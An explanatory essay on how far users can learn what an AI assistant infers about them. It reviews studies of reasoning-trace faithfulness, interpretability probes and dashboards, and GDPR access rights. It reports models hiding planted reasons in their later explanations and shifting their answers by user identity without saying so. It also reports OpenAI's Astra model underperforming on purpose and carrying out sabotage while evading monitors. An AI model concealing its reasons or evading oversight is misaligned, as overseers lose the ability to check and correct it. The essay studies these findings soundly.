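Reasoning of this kind can still be true. If the assistant settled on rice immediately because Nora avoids gluten, and then wrote three more sentences about gluten, the trace would still give the right reason, even though it was written after the decision. The agreement figure also counts against a model that works towards an answer and states it only in the last line, as a good mathematics student might. The study undermines the impression that a reader is watching the decision happen, because a trace that considers pasta, then potatoes, then rice may describe a choice the model had already made.

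### Explanations on request

When a product shows no reasoning, Nora can ask, "Why rice?", but the model's answer may not draw on the original trace at all. OpenAI's instructions for gpt-oss tell developers that once the model has given a final answer, they should drop its earlier reasoning from its input in later turns, except in some cases of tool use. The model then has only the visible conversation, so it has to infer why someone might have suggested rice, much as an outsider would.

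Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models' later explanations of their answers by supplying the reason themselves in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists with a predictable member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave that member out, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

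Some of the sentences were extreme, such as one that rejected Einstein because "I hate human". Others were plausible, such as one claiming that propagandists had misused his name. Finally, the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They sampled each of 50 questions 100 times per model and condition.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected member in the list, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
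| With an extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| With a plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Explanation acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Explanation acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The middle rows are good evidence that the reasoning trace affects the answer, because changing one sentence of the trace removed Einstein from most lists. The last rows give reason to doubt the explanations models give afterward. The models typically left out the planted reason and gave a more respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

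Some of the acknowledgement rates may be too low. According to the paper, models were asked the follow-up question only when the expected member had disappeared from the list, but it also reports 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every response with a planted reason. If DeepSeek-R1 was also asked to explain the absence of names that were still on its list, its acknowledgement rate of 35.3 percent could be as high as 63 percent among answers that had changed. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5 to 7 percent.

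Hao and colleagues describe the result as concealment. A simpler possible explanation is that a "why" question prompts the model to write a likely-sounding reason, whether or not it matches the trace. But that doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones. Training that discourages offensive statements may have made it less likely to repeat the extreme reasons. By the same logic, though nobody has tested this, an assistant trained to be careful about health might explain a rice suggestion with "you avoid gluten" more readily than with "I suspected you were ill".

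Where a reason appears also matters. In a smaller case study, the researchers moved the instruction from the reasoning to the user's message, and the model then attributed the omission to the user's request. A memory entry is also part of the input, so an assistant may be more likely to cite "eats gluten-free" than a conclusion it reached in its own reasoning. If so, later explanations would work best for beliefs Nora can already read on her memory page.

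### Adapting to the user without mentioning it

Assistants can tailor an answer to a person without being asked. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that models made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only revealed it through indirect cues. They argue that chatbots should tell users when identity has influenced a recommendation.

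*DAIQ* (2025) looked for this influence in questions that don't state who is asking, by comparing a model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told the user's gender. In all three models, the ordinary answer was closer to the one for the gender the model would have guessed, which the paper calls "silent personalization". However, the guess may not have caused the answer, because the wording of the question could have led to both.

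Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, avoided this problem by keeping the question the same and changing only the user. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can put the user's account email address in the context window. They added a short memory file with a name and professional background. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

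The tasks were unrelated to who was asking. In one, Claude said what it would do in an ethical dilemma, then how confident it was that it would act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded a response, or handled a request that might be harmful. Each identity received about 100 items per task.

Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known AI figures than for the general public, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The differences were larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence was 5.0 points lower and suspicion of borderline requests was 7.3 points lower. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment and consider it an accident of training.

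Claude's reasoning referred to the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 percent), according to a language model that read the records.

This number is not an acknowledgement rate like those in the cue test, because the shifts are averages over many items and no one can tell which individual answers the identity changed. A model might also reasonably not comment on a one-point change. The researchers saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full traces may have contained more.

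A further test suggests that the summaries may not explain the omission. When the researchers turned reasoning off, confidence still fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for well-known AI figures, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 with reasoning on. Most of this effect therefore didn't depend on written reasoning, so even a full trace might not have revealed it.

Zhong and colleagues also compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity. Among older models, GLM-4.6 referred to the user in 64 percent of traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 percent.

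Nora is not a well-known AI researcher, and these results don't show that an assistant would treat her differently. Even celebrities from outside AI barely changed Claude's confidence. The results are relevant to her only because the reasoning may not show when a detail about the user has altered an answer on an unrelated subject.

Claude seems more likely to mention the user when a detail about them is stated outright. When the researchers described a user's job in AI safety testing instead of relying on a recognisable name, Claude mentioned the user in up to 25 percent of its responses for some identities. A memory entry stating that Nora is a pharmacist may therefore be more likely to appear in the reasoning than an unstated judgement that she is a non-expert.

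If the assistant simplifies an answer about drug interactions because of that judgement, the reasoning summary might read "Explaining drug interactions clearly", which would give Nora no reason to object. She would learn more by repeating the question in unpersonalised chats, half of them beginning "I'm a pharmacist".

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Many researchers who accept these results still defend reasoning traces as evidence. They mainly argue that a model has less room to leave things out when it needs to write to solve the problem. A person can choose dinner without notes but can't easily multiply two six-digit numbers without them, and the notes for the multiplication will show the actual calculation. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in models, and their own results are consistent with it. Nearly all responses to the hardest competition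 problems contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems often had none.

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted flawed steps into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B as it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. The flawed step had a lasting effect on the model's activations in hard cases, but the effect soon faded in easy ones. This contrast follows partly from how the researchers defined hard cases, which were those where flawed reasoning worsened the model's performance. The activations also show that the effect in hard cases persisted over many later steps.

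The study of performative reasoning is evidence against this defence. Agreement between the trace and the model's commitment tended to be lower in settings where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. The two findings can both be true, since one concerns whether the model uses the text and the other concerns when the answer forms. A model may need its first ten steps and then write thirty it doesn't need, so the fact that a task required reasoning doesn't show that every step contributed to the answer.

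Most personalisation doesn't require written reasoning. The model can choose rice over pasta for Nora, or plain words over technical ones, without putting anything about the choice in the trace. Scheduling six medicines around meals would depend much more on written reasoning, so the trace would probably be a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

The other defence is that a trace can be useful without being complete. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their final answers to programming requests that contained cues about the user. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the answers than in the reasoning, so someone who read only the answers would have missed many cases in which the reasoning mentioned the user's nationality. Such references were also more common on easier problems, so a trace can contain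 them even when the task is simple.

Incomplete traces are particularly useful to someone who can read a lot of them. Suppose a model has a fault that influences many conversations, and its reasoning mentions the fault only 25 percent of the time. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of ten traces mentions it is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

A company with millions of conversations would almost certainly find it, while Nora has a one-in-four chance of finding it in her one conversation about dinner. Reasoning traces are therefore much better evidence about a model in general than about a single answer.

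A single reader learns more from what a trace contains than from what it omits. If Nora sees "she may be unwell" in a trace, she discovers an inference about her that her memory page may never have listed, and she can correct it whether or not it affected the recipe. She learns very little if the trace doesn't mention her health.

Training can also make reasoning more open. Jia and colleagues changed how models learn from their own attempts to favour answers that depend on the written reasoning over answers that come straight from the prompt. Afterwards, models that took shortcuts in arithmetic and code repair were more likely to reveal them in the trace. The models were small and the researchers had set up the shortcuts, so it is not yet known whether the method would expose an unstated assumption about a user.

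### The decline in monitorability

AI companies use automated systems to read the trace and flag misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well these systems can detect a problem from the reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace that omits most of what shaped an answer is still monitorable if it reveals the misbehaviour.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models had little control over what their reasoning text contained. It considered this reassuring for now and began publishing the measurement with each new model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

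OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, states that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling its own reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

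OpenAI adds that its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and by its own evaluations Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour does not offset the loss of monitorability, because the less the reasoning reveals, the harder it is to confirm that the behaviour is better.

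These tests concerned misconduct such as sabotage and didn't measure how often Astra's reasoning mentions a user's health or expertise. The effect on users is likely indirect. If newer models write less about what influences them, reasoning summaries will include less of it too, however carefully a company prepares them, because a summary can't recover information missing from the trace.

Part of the concern is about the design of future models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's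 reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that "others might" go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

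## Reading the model's beliefs about a user from its internals

An assistant may judge Nora a non-expert without mentioning it in its written reasoning. If that judgement affects its answers, it must still be present in the model's activations. Researchers have built several tools for reading such judgements, and one team has shown users the readings on a screen. The tools need direct access to the activations, so people who use a commercial assistant can't run them. The research therefore comes from groups working with open-weight models and from companies studying their own models.

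### How a probe produces a percentage

A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activations. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_d x_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The $x$ values are the activations and the $\theta$ values are the weights. In the model that Chen and colleagues examined, $d$ is 5,120, but three numbers are enough for an example. Suppose a probe for "non-expert" has the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and Nora's message produces the activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The total is

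$$0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times (-1.0) + (-0.4) \times 0.5 = 1.1$$

and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so the probe reads 75 percent.

A researcher trains the probe's weights on conversations with known labels until the probe gives high values for users labelled non-expert and low values for everyone else. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each value of an attribute, such as one for "male" and another for "female", so the two percentages did not have to add up to 100.

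A reading of 75 percent means that Nora's activations resemble those of users labelled non-expert in training. It can't be taken as a 75 percent chance that she is a non-expert unless someone has checked the probe's percentages against people like her.

### Why a readable property may not be in use

Activations carry much information about the input, and a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the answer. In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the designers of the Harvard dashboard, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe for socioeconomic status labels this user wealthy. But the car's name is itself associated with wealth, so the probe may be detecting a property of the words rather than the model's conclusion about the user.

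Steering can help to settle this. The tester adds a vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes, with a strength $N$, and checks whether the answer changes:

$$x' = x + N v$$

In the small example, let $v$ be the probe's weights and $N$ be −2. Nora's activations become 0.4, −1.6 and 1.3, the total falls to −0.68, and the probe's reading drops from 75 to 34 percent. Pushing the activations against the probe's weights always lowers its reading, so the drop proves nothing. A change in the text, such as more technical answers for Nora, would be relevant evidence. In the study of editable film profiles, steering moved a probe's reading through nearly the full range from 0 to 1, but the recommendations hardly changed.

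A successful steering test has limits too. Any large change to a model's activations can alter what it writes, so the tester needs to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size. If the answer changes only after a change much larger than any real conversation produces, the test shows how the model could use the information, which may differ from how it normally does.

### The Harvard dashboard

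Before 2024, researchers had suggested showing such readings to users but, according to Chen and colleagues, had not tested how people would react. Chen and colleagues built a prototype, TalkTuner, that placed a dashboard covering four user attributes beside a chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

| Attribute | Possible values | Best accuracy of reading probes | Success of steering |
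|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% | 93% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or beyond | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% | 97% |

The accuracy figures come from conversations written by language models, because the researchers had no large collection of real chats labelled with users' attributes. The models wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user played an assigned role. The researchers trained the probes on 80 percent of these and tested them on the rest.

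The system took each reading by adding an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applying the probe to the activations at its final token. The added sentence makes the model's judgement easier to detect, but it may also cause the model to form that judgement. A model that would have answered a question about dinner without guessing Nora's education has to guess when the text ends with an unfinished sentence about her education.

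To steer the model's answers, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer. These were slightly less accurate at reading the user's attributes, at 91 to 96 percent, but better at changing the answers. The test used 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 then matched each answer to its setting. It was right 93 to 100 percent of the time with the second set of probes and 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes, where guessing would be right about half the time.

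Each attribute on the dashboard started as "unknown" and then showed its most likely value with a percentage. A user who disagreed could pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100 percent, and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, 16 of them students or researchers. They asked for advice on an outfit for a party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. For one task they had an ordinary chat window, for another they could see the dashboard, and for a third they could also change it. Afterwards the study team interviewed them and compared the dashboard's readings with what participants had reported about themselves.

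After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. All 19 participants held a college degree or higher, all were apparently between 18 and 64, and 11 were women. A display that ignored the conversation and always showed "adult, college or beyond, female" would have been right about 86 percent of the time. The researchers couldn't honestly have built in that guess, but because it would have been right more often, the 78 percent is little evidence that the probes could tell one participant from another.

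The chatbot's behaviour provides better evidence. The dashboard classified one man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. Although the dashboard had his gender wrong, it apparently showed correctly how the model represented him, and Chen and colleagues report several such cases. Accuracy about the model is more useful to someone who wants to know why an answer looks odd.

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he moved socioeconomic status towards "low". Three received longer or more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers with gender set to male, said she was sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". These are single comparisons under strong steering,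 so they don't show how often the chatbot would treat real users this way. Still, people without training in interpretability can use the controls to find problems the designers had not expected, such as the shortened trip.

Participants strongly wanted to see the readings (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0). Several preferred the controls to writing a long description of themselves in every prompt.

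### Asking a second model what the activations contain

A probe predicts only the attribute it was trained on, so a dashboard for 50 attributes would need at least 50 probes. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the probes with a second language model, the decoder, that answers questions about the first model's activations. The work comes from Transluce, which researches the behaviour of AI systems.

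The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the placeholders' activations with activations from the original model and train the decoder to answer the question correctly.

Choi and colleagues count the decoder's answer as correct if it matches what the model acts on, whether or not that is true of the user. They call this a revealed belief. For example, if a model has read a conversation and is then asked where to renew a driving licence, naming an office in Tokyo reveals a belief that the user lives in Japan. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads several such answers and estimates which value they assume. The researchers built their training data from 80 attributes and could hold back six to test whether the decoder could handle new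 ones.

The next test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had stated their gender. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the person's stated gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the model was asked directly. Both figures are low, but a perfect decoder would repeat the model's mistakes, so comparing its answers with the model's revealed beliefs is a fairer test. On that test the decoder scored 73 percent, better than a linear probe trained on people's true gender. Probes trained on true labels, as is common, may therefore measure who the users are more than what the model believes about them.

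With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched users' stated gender 47 percent of the time, while the model's answers to direct questions matched it 26 percent of the time in free text and 6 percent in multiple choice. A user who asked the model "What gender do you think I am?" would often have learned nothing. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models grow more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one may simply be better trained to avoid guessing people's gender.

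The revealed beliefs are difficult to measure. When the researchers asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation contained. They found only two requests that worked for gender, an encyclopedia entry and an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both gave the same result. They found none that worked for the other attributes or for the larger model. The 73 percent figure therefore covers only gender in the smaller model, and only conversations in which the model behaved consistently.

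The study also gives a clear example of a readable property that doesn't control the answer. The researchers adjusted the model's activations until a decoder gave a different reply, such as "male" instead of "female". With a decoder that read one middle layer, the reply soon switched, but the model's behaviour changed much less. Adjustments based on a decoder that read every layer could change the behaviour too, although both decoders had read the property about equally well.

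In a separate test, the researchers found small groups of neurons, the individual units of the network, that pushed the model towards France, India or South Korea as the user's country. When they turned up one of these groups, both the model's answers and the decoder's moved towards that country, although the decoder had not been trained on anything like this. This supports the decoder more strongly than the reading scores do, because the researchers had found the neurons by a different method.

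Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by training a decoder to predict the model's behaviour from its activations. The activations first pass through a small set of learned concepts, so a researcher can check which concepts the decoder's prediction relied on.

### Descriptions without a question

If someone asks a decoder whether the model takes a user for a Russian speaker, the decoder may answer yes because the question makes that plausible, without using any information from the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) raises this objection and describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that works without a question.

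One model turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. A second model sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where AR is the second model. A text that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. In the versions the researchers evaluated, the reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, and the texts mentioned traits of the user such as gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues to them.

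The method has uncovered a false belief about a user in a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from early in its training, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The researchers traced the behavior to training data in which some prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not. The model had apparently learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

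Nobody would have thought to build a probe for that belief. But the same method also produces false claims about the conversation at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. If Nora read in a description that she had discussed a named clinic with the assistant, the medical theme might be real but the clinic invented. She could look for the clinic in her own messages, but she could not check a claim about what the model had concluded that way.

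Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write and covers the activation at only one token of the conversation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Belief Self-Distillation

The methods so far were mostly designed for reading, with steering as a later check. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, a September paper from Munich, trained a single representation for both purposes. The procedure works as follows:

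1. The researchers give a model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. The probabilities it assigns to the options are its belief, $b$.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation alone. A matrix $A$ compresses its activations $h_T$ at the last token, which are 4,096 numbers, to a user vector of 128 numbers: $v = A h_T$.
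3. A second copy, the student, receives the question without the conversation. Another matrix, $B$, expands the user vector and adds it to the student's activations: $\tilde{h}_S = h_S + Bv$.
4. The student answers the question, and training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to bring its probabilities $\hat{b}$ closer to $b$. The weights of both copies stay fixed.

The student has never seen the conversation, so whatever it needs to reproduce the belief has to pass through the 128 numbers. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over conversations and attributes:

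$$D_{\text{KL}}(b \,\|\, \hat{b}) = \sum_i b_i \ln \frac{b_i}{\hat{b}_i}$$

If the belief about Nora's income is 0.7 for low, 0.2 for middle and 0.1 for high, and the student outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were identical.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the vector and scored them with macro-F1, which combines the share of a probe's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and gives rare values the same weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.67, compared with 0.32 for random vectors. Probes on the full activations scored 0.70, so compression to 128 numbers lost very little.

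To write a belief into the model, they subtracted the average user vector for one value, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female", and added the difference to the model's activations through $B$. They then counted how often the model's answer to the multiple-choice question flipped to the new value. They tested 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations each.

| Model | Using the user vector | Using raw activations | Random vector |
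|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The Llama result is by far the strongest of the three. Even random vectors flipped more than a quarter of Qwen3's answers.

Part of the advantage comes from the design. $A$ and $B$ were trained to control the answers to these multiple-choice questions, and the test counted changes in answers to the same questions. The raw activations had no such training, so the gap between 78 and 21 percent mainly shows that the training succeeded.

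The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, steering one attribute changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time, which is more often than steering with the raw activations changed the intended attribute. A user who corrected their gender on a dashboard built this way might also change the model's guesses about their income or politics.

### Stated attributes and natural conversations

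In many earlier studies, researchers explicitly told the model about the user, or used obvious stereotypes, and then trained a probe to detect the resulting belief. Holmov and colleagues tested how well such probes work on beliefs the model forms during natural conversations. They put sentences like "I don't have much money" before ordinary requests and trained probes on the model's activations. The Llama probes scored 0.99 on other examples with stated attributes, but only 0.43 on beliefs formed during natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on those natural beliefs scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the stated attributes.

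The researchers conclude that stated and inferred attributes may look substantially different inside the model, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Each value had only four phrasings, and the test changed the requests but reused the phrasings. A probe could therefore reach 0.99 by recognising sentences it had already seen, and it would then fail on natural conversations however the model represented the attributes.

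On either reading, a high score on artificial examples is weak evidence of accuracy with real users. The Harvard probes are an intermediate case, since their training conversations implied an attribute over several turns. Their accuracy also fell from at least 94 percent to 78 percent when real people used them, although the two figures are hard to compare because the group of participants was small and unusual.

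### Whether these are beliefs

Holmov and colleagues define a model's belief about a user as the answers it gives to the researchers' questions. This definition avoids treating the user's real attributes as the model's beliefs, but it makes the belief depend on the model being asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly note that follow-up questions let a model combine clues it had not combined while writing its answer. The model may have had no view of Nora's income until it was asked to choose from three options.

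The answers also depended somewhat on the wording. The researchers used at least four versions of the question about each attribute and changed the order of the options. On average, 72 to 78 percent of the versions agreed with the most common answer. Averaging across versions makes the measurement steadier, but an answer that changes with the wording about a quarter of the time is less stable than the word "belief" suggests.

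Better evidence would be an edit to the user vector that changes the model's ordinary answers. The paper gives some examples, including edits that changed the main character of a story and a film recommendation. In another experiment, changing the model's estimate of a user's intentions changed how often it declined requests. These results make it harder to argue that the vector matters only for answering quizzes, but the only systematic test of ordinary behaviour covered one attribute, the user's intentions, in one model.

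The researchers also chose the 13 attributes in advance. Five are demographic, and the rest describe how the user deals with the AI system, such as their trust in it, their emotional state and the complexity of their reasoning. Complexity of reasoning is fairly close to the judgement that Nora is a non-expert. No attribute covers illness, so a display of all 13 would leave out the inference she would probably most like to see. A decoder that accepts any question isn't limited to preset attributes, but someone still has to think of what to ask.

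All three models have seven or eight billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Holmov and colleagues studied a single layer in each and say that other sizes and architectures remain untested. Commercial assistants are much larger, and only the companies that run them could repeat the experiment on them.

### What a displayed guess does to the reader

Over all turns of conversation, the dashboard's readings were 59 percent accurate for women and 70 percent accurate for men, and several women voiced frustration. One said she felt "a little offended" at not being understood. Five participants said it was uncomfortable that the chatbot inferred their demographics at all. Six said seeing the readings could be uncomfortable, especially when they were wrong. A correct reading can be unpleasant too, as when a person with little money has to click "low" to get suitable answers.

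Most participants still preferred to know what the model believed about them. One said that if the chatbot was going to have such a picture of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. This is reasonable if the picture exists and affects the answers, but a reading alone can't establish that. If the picture doesn't affect the answers, a dashboard might insult someone with a guess that the model never used.

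The dashboard might also present the model's default assumption as a finding about the user. In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the user vectors of different people were very similar, and their average corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning. Llama chose "university" over "school" in 94 percent of conversations. If a dashboard told Nora that the assistant took her for a European man with a university education, she might search her messages for whatever had given that impression, when the model had only used its default. The dashboard should therefore show how often the model makes the same guess about other users. A reading that moves away from the default during the conversation is more informative than the default.

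Other people can also use a readable guess about a user. Some of the Harvard participants worried that advertisers would use the readings. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be misused to profile users, and say nobody should use the extracted vectors to make decisions about individuals. Without such a display, the guess about Nora's health exists only while the model computes an answer. Showing it to her means recording it, and a company might keep the record.

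### Which internal states a model can put into words

Nora would not need these methods of reading the model's internals if she could ask the assistant what it had concluded about her and trust its answer. Anthropic's research from July 2026 suggests that such answers would be reliable for some of a model's internal states but not for others.

The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. It starts from a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, which records how a small change in that layer's activations affects the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Applying it to an activation $h$ gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

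$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts identifies words the model is generally ready to output, even if it outputs nothing like them in this conversation. The patterns linked to these words make up the J-space.

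For the question "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider" before Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. The model had used a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space contains no more than a few dozen concepts at once, and over nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

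In the experiment most relevant to users, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the text was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that guided its writing was separate from the information it used to describe the text.

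If judgements about people work in the same way, an assistant could tell Nora that it considers her an expert but keep writing for a beginner. The answer and the simplified style would come from different parts of the model's computation. Rewording the question or training the model to be honest would not fix this, because the answer would already be accurate about the part the model can report. Nobody has yet tested this for a user's expertise, and languages may be a special case because models get so much practice at continuing text. The explanation would fit the earlier finding that Claude's treatment of well-known AI researchers shifted even with its written reasoning switched off.

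Much of the remaining internal activity handles grammar, spelling and simple recall, so the low share doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a model's beliefs about people are hidden. The method essentially finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss one that takes several, as "non-expert" may. Its results are also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Claude's ability to report the patterns is not very surprising, because the researchers began by looking for patterns the model could put into words. The more important discovery is that the patterns affect reasoning.

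Nora might therefore find one of the two hidden judgements about her easier to learn about than the other. To suspect an illness, the model has to combine a diet, an appointment and perhaps the time of night, and multi-step reasoning seems to depend on the J-space. The word "ill" could appear there before the assistant suggests plain rice, and the assistant might admit the suspicion if she asked. Choosing simpler words for her is more like continuing a text in Spanish, so she is likely to learn more about that judgement from the "I'm a pharmacist" test than from asking.

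## What the law lets a person demand to see

Nora can't run a probe on a commercial assistant, but she can ask the company behind it for her data. In the European Union, the GDPR gives her a right to the information a company holds about her, which includes most of what an assistant has recorded about her. It also gives her a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but that right rarely applies to a chat.

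### Access and correction under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it is processing their personal data and get a copy of that data. If the company didn't collect the data from them, they can also ask where it came from. The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

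In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the copy a person receives in response to an access request must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their data. A memory summary that leaves out "unsuitable" details would therefore not satisfy such a request.

These rights cover only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. According to the Court's press release, personal data can include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to the person. The case arose under an older directive, but the GDPR kept essentially the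 same definition.

An examiner's comment is much like an inferred belief, because the examiner reads what a candidate wrote and concludes something about the candidate's ability that the candidate never stated. If an assistant's profile of Nora contains "may have a health condition", those words relate to her in the same way, although a model wrote them.

Correcting such a sentence may be harder than getting a copy of it. In Nowak's case, the Court explained that a candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers after the exam, because those answers accurately show what he knew at the time. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if a comment didn't record what the examiner thought.

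If Nora was cooking for her brother, "eats gluten-free" is like the mixed-up exam scripts, and she has a strong case for correction. Her case for correcting the suspected illness is less clear. The company could argue that "may have a health condition" accurately records what its system inferred, just as a harsh comment accurately records an examiner's view. This argument seems weak if the assistant uses the sentence as information about her health, because the Court judges accuracy by the purpose of the data. How the rule applies to a language model's guesses is unsettled.

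### The right to an explanation

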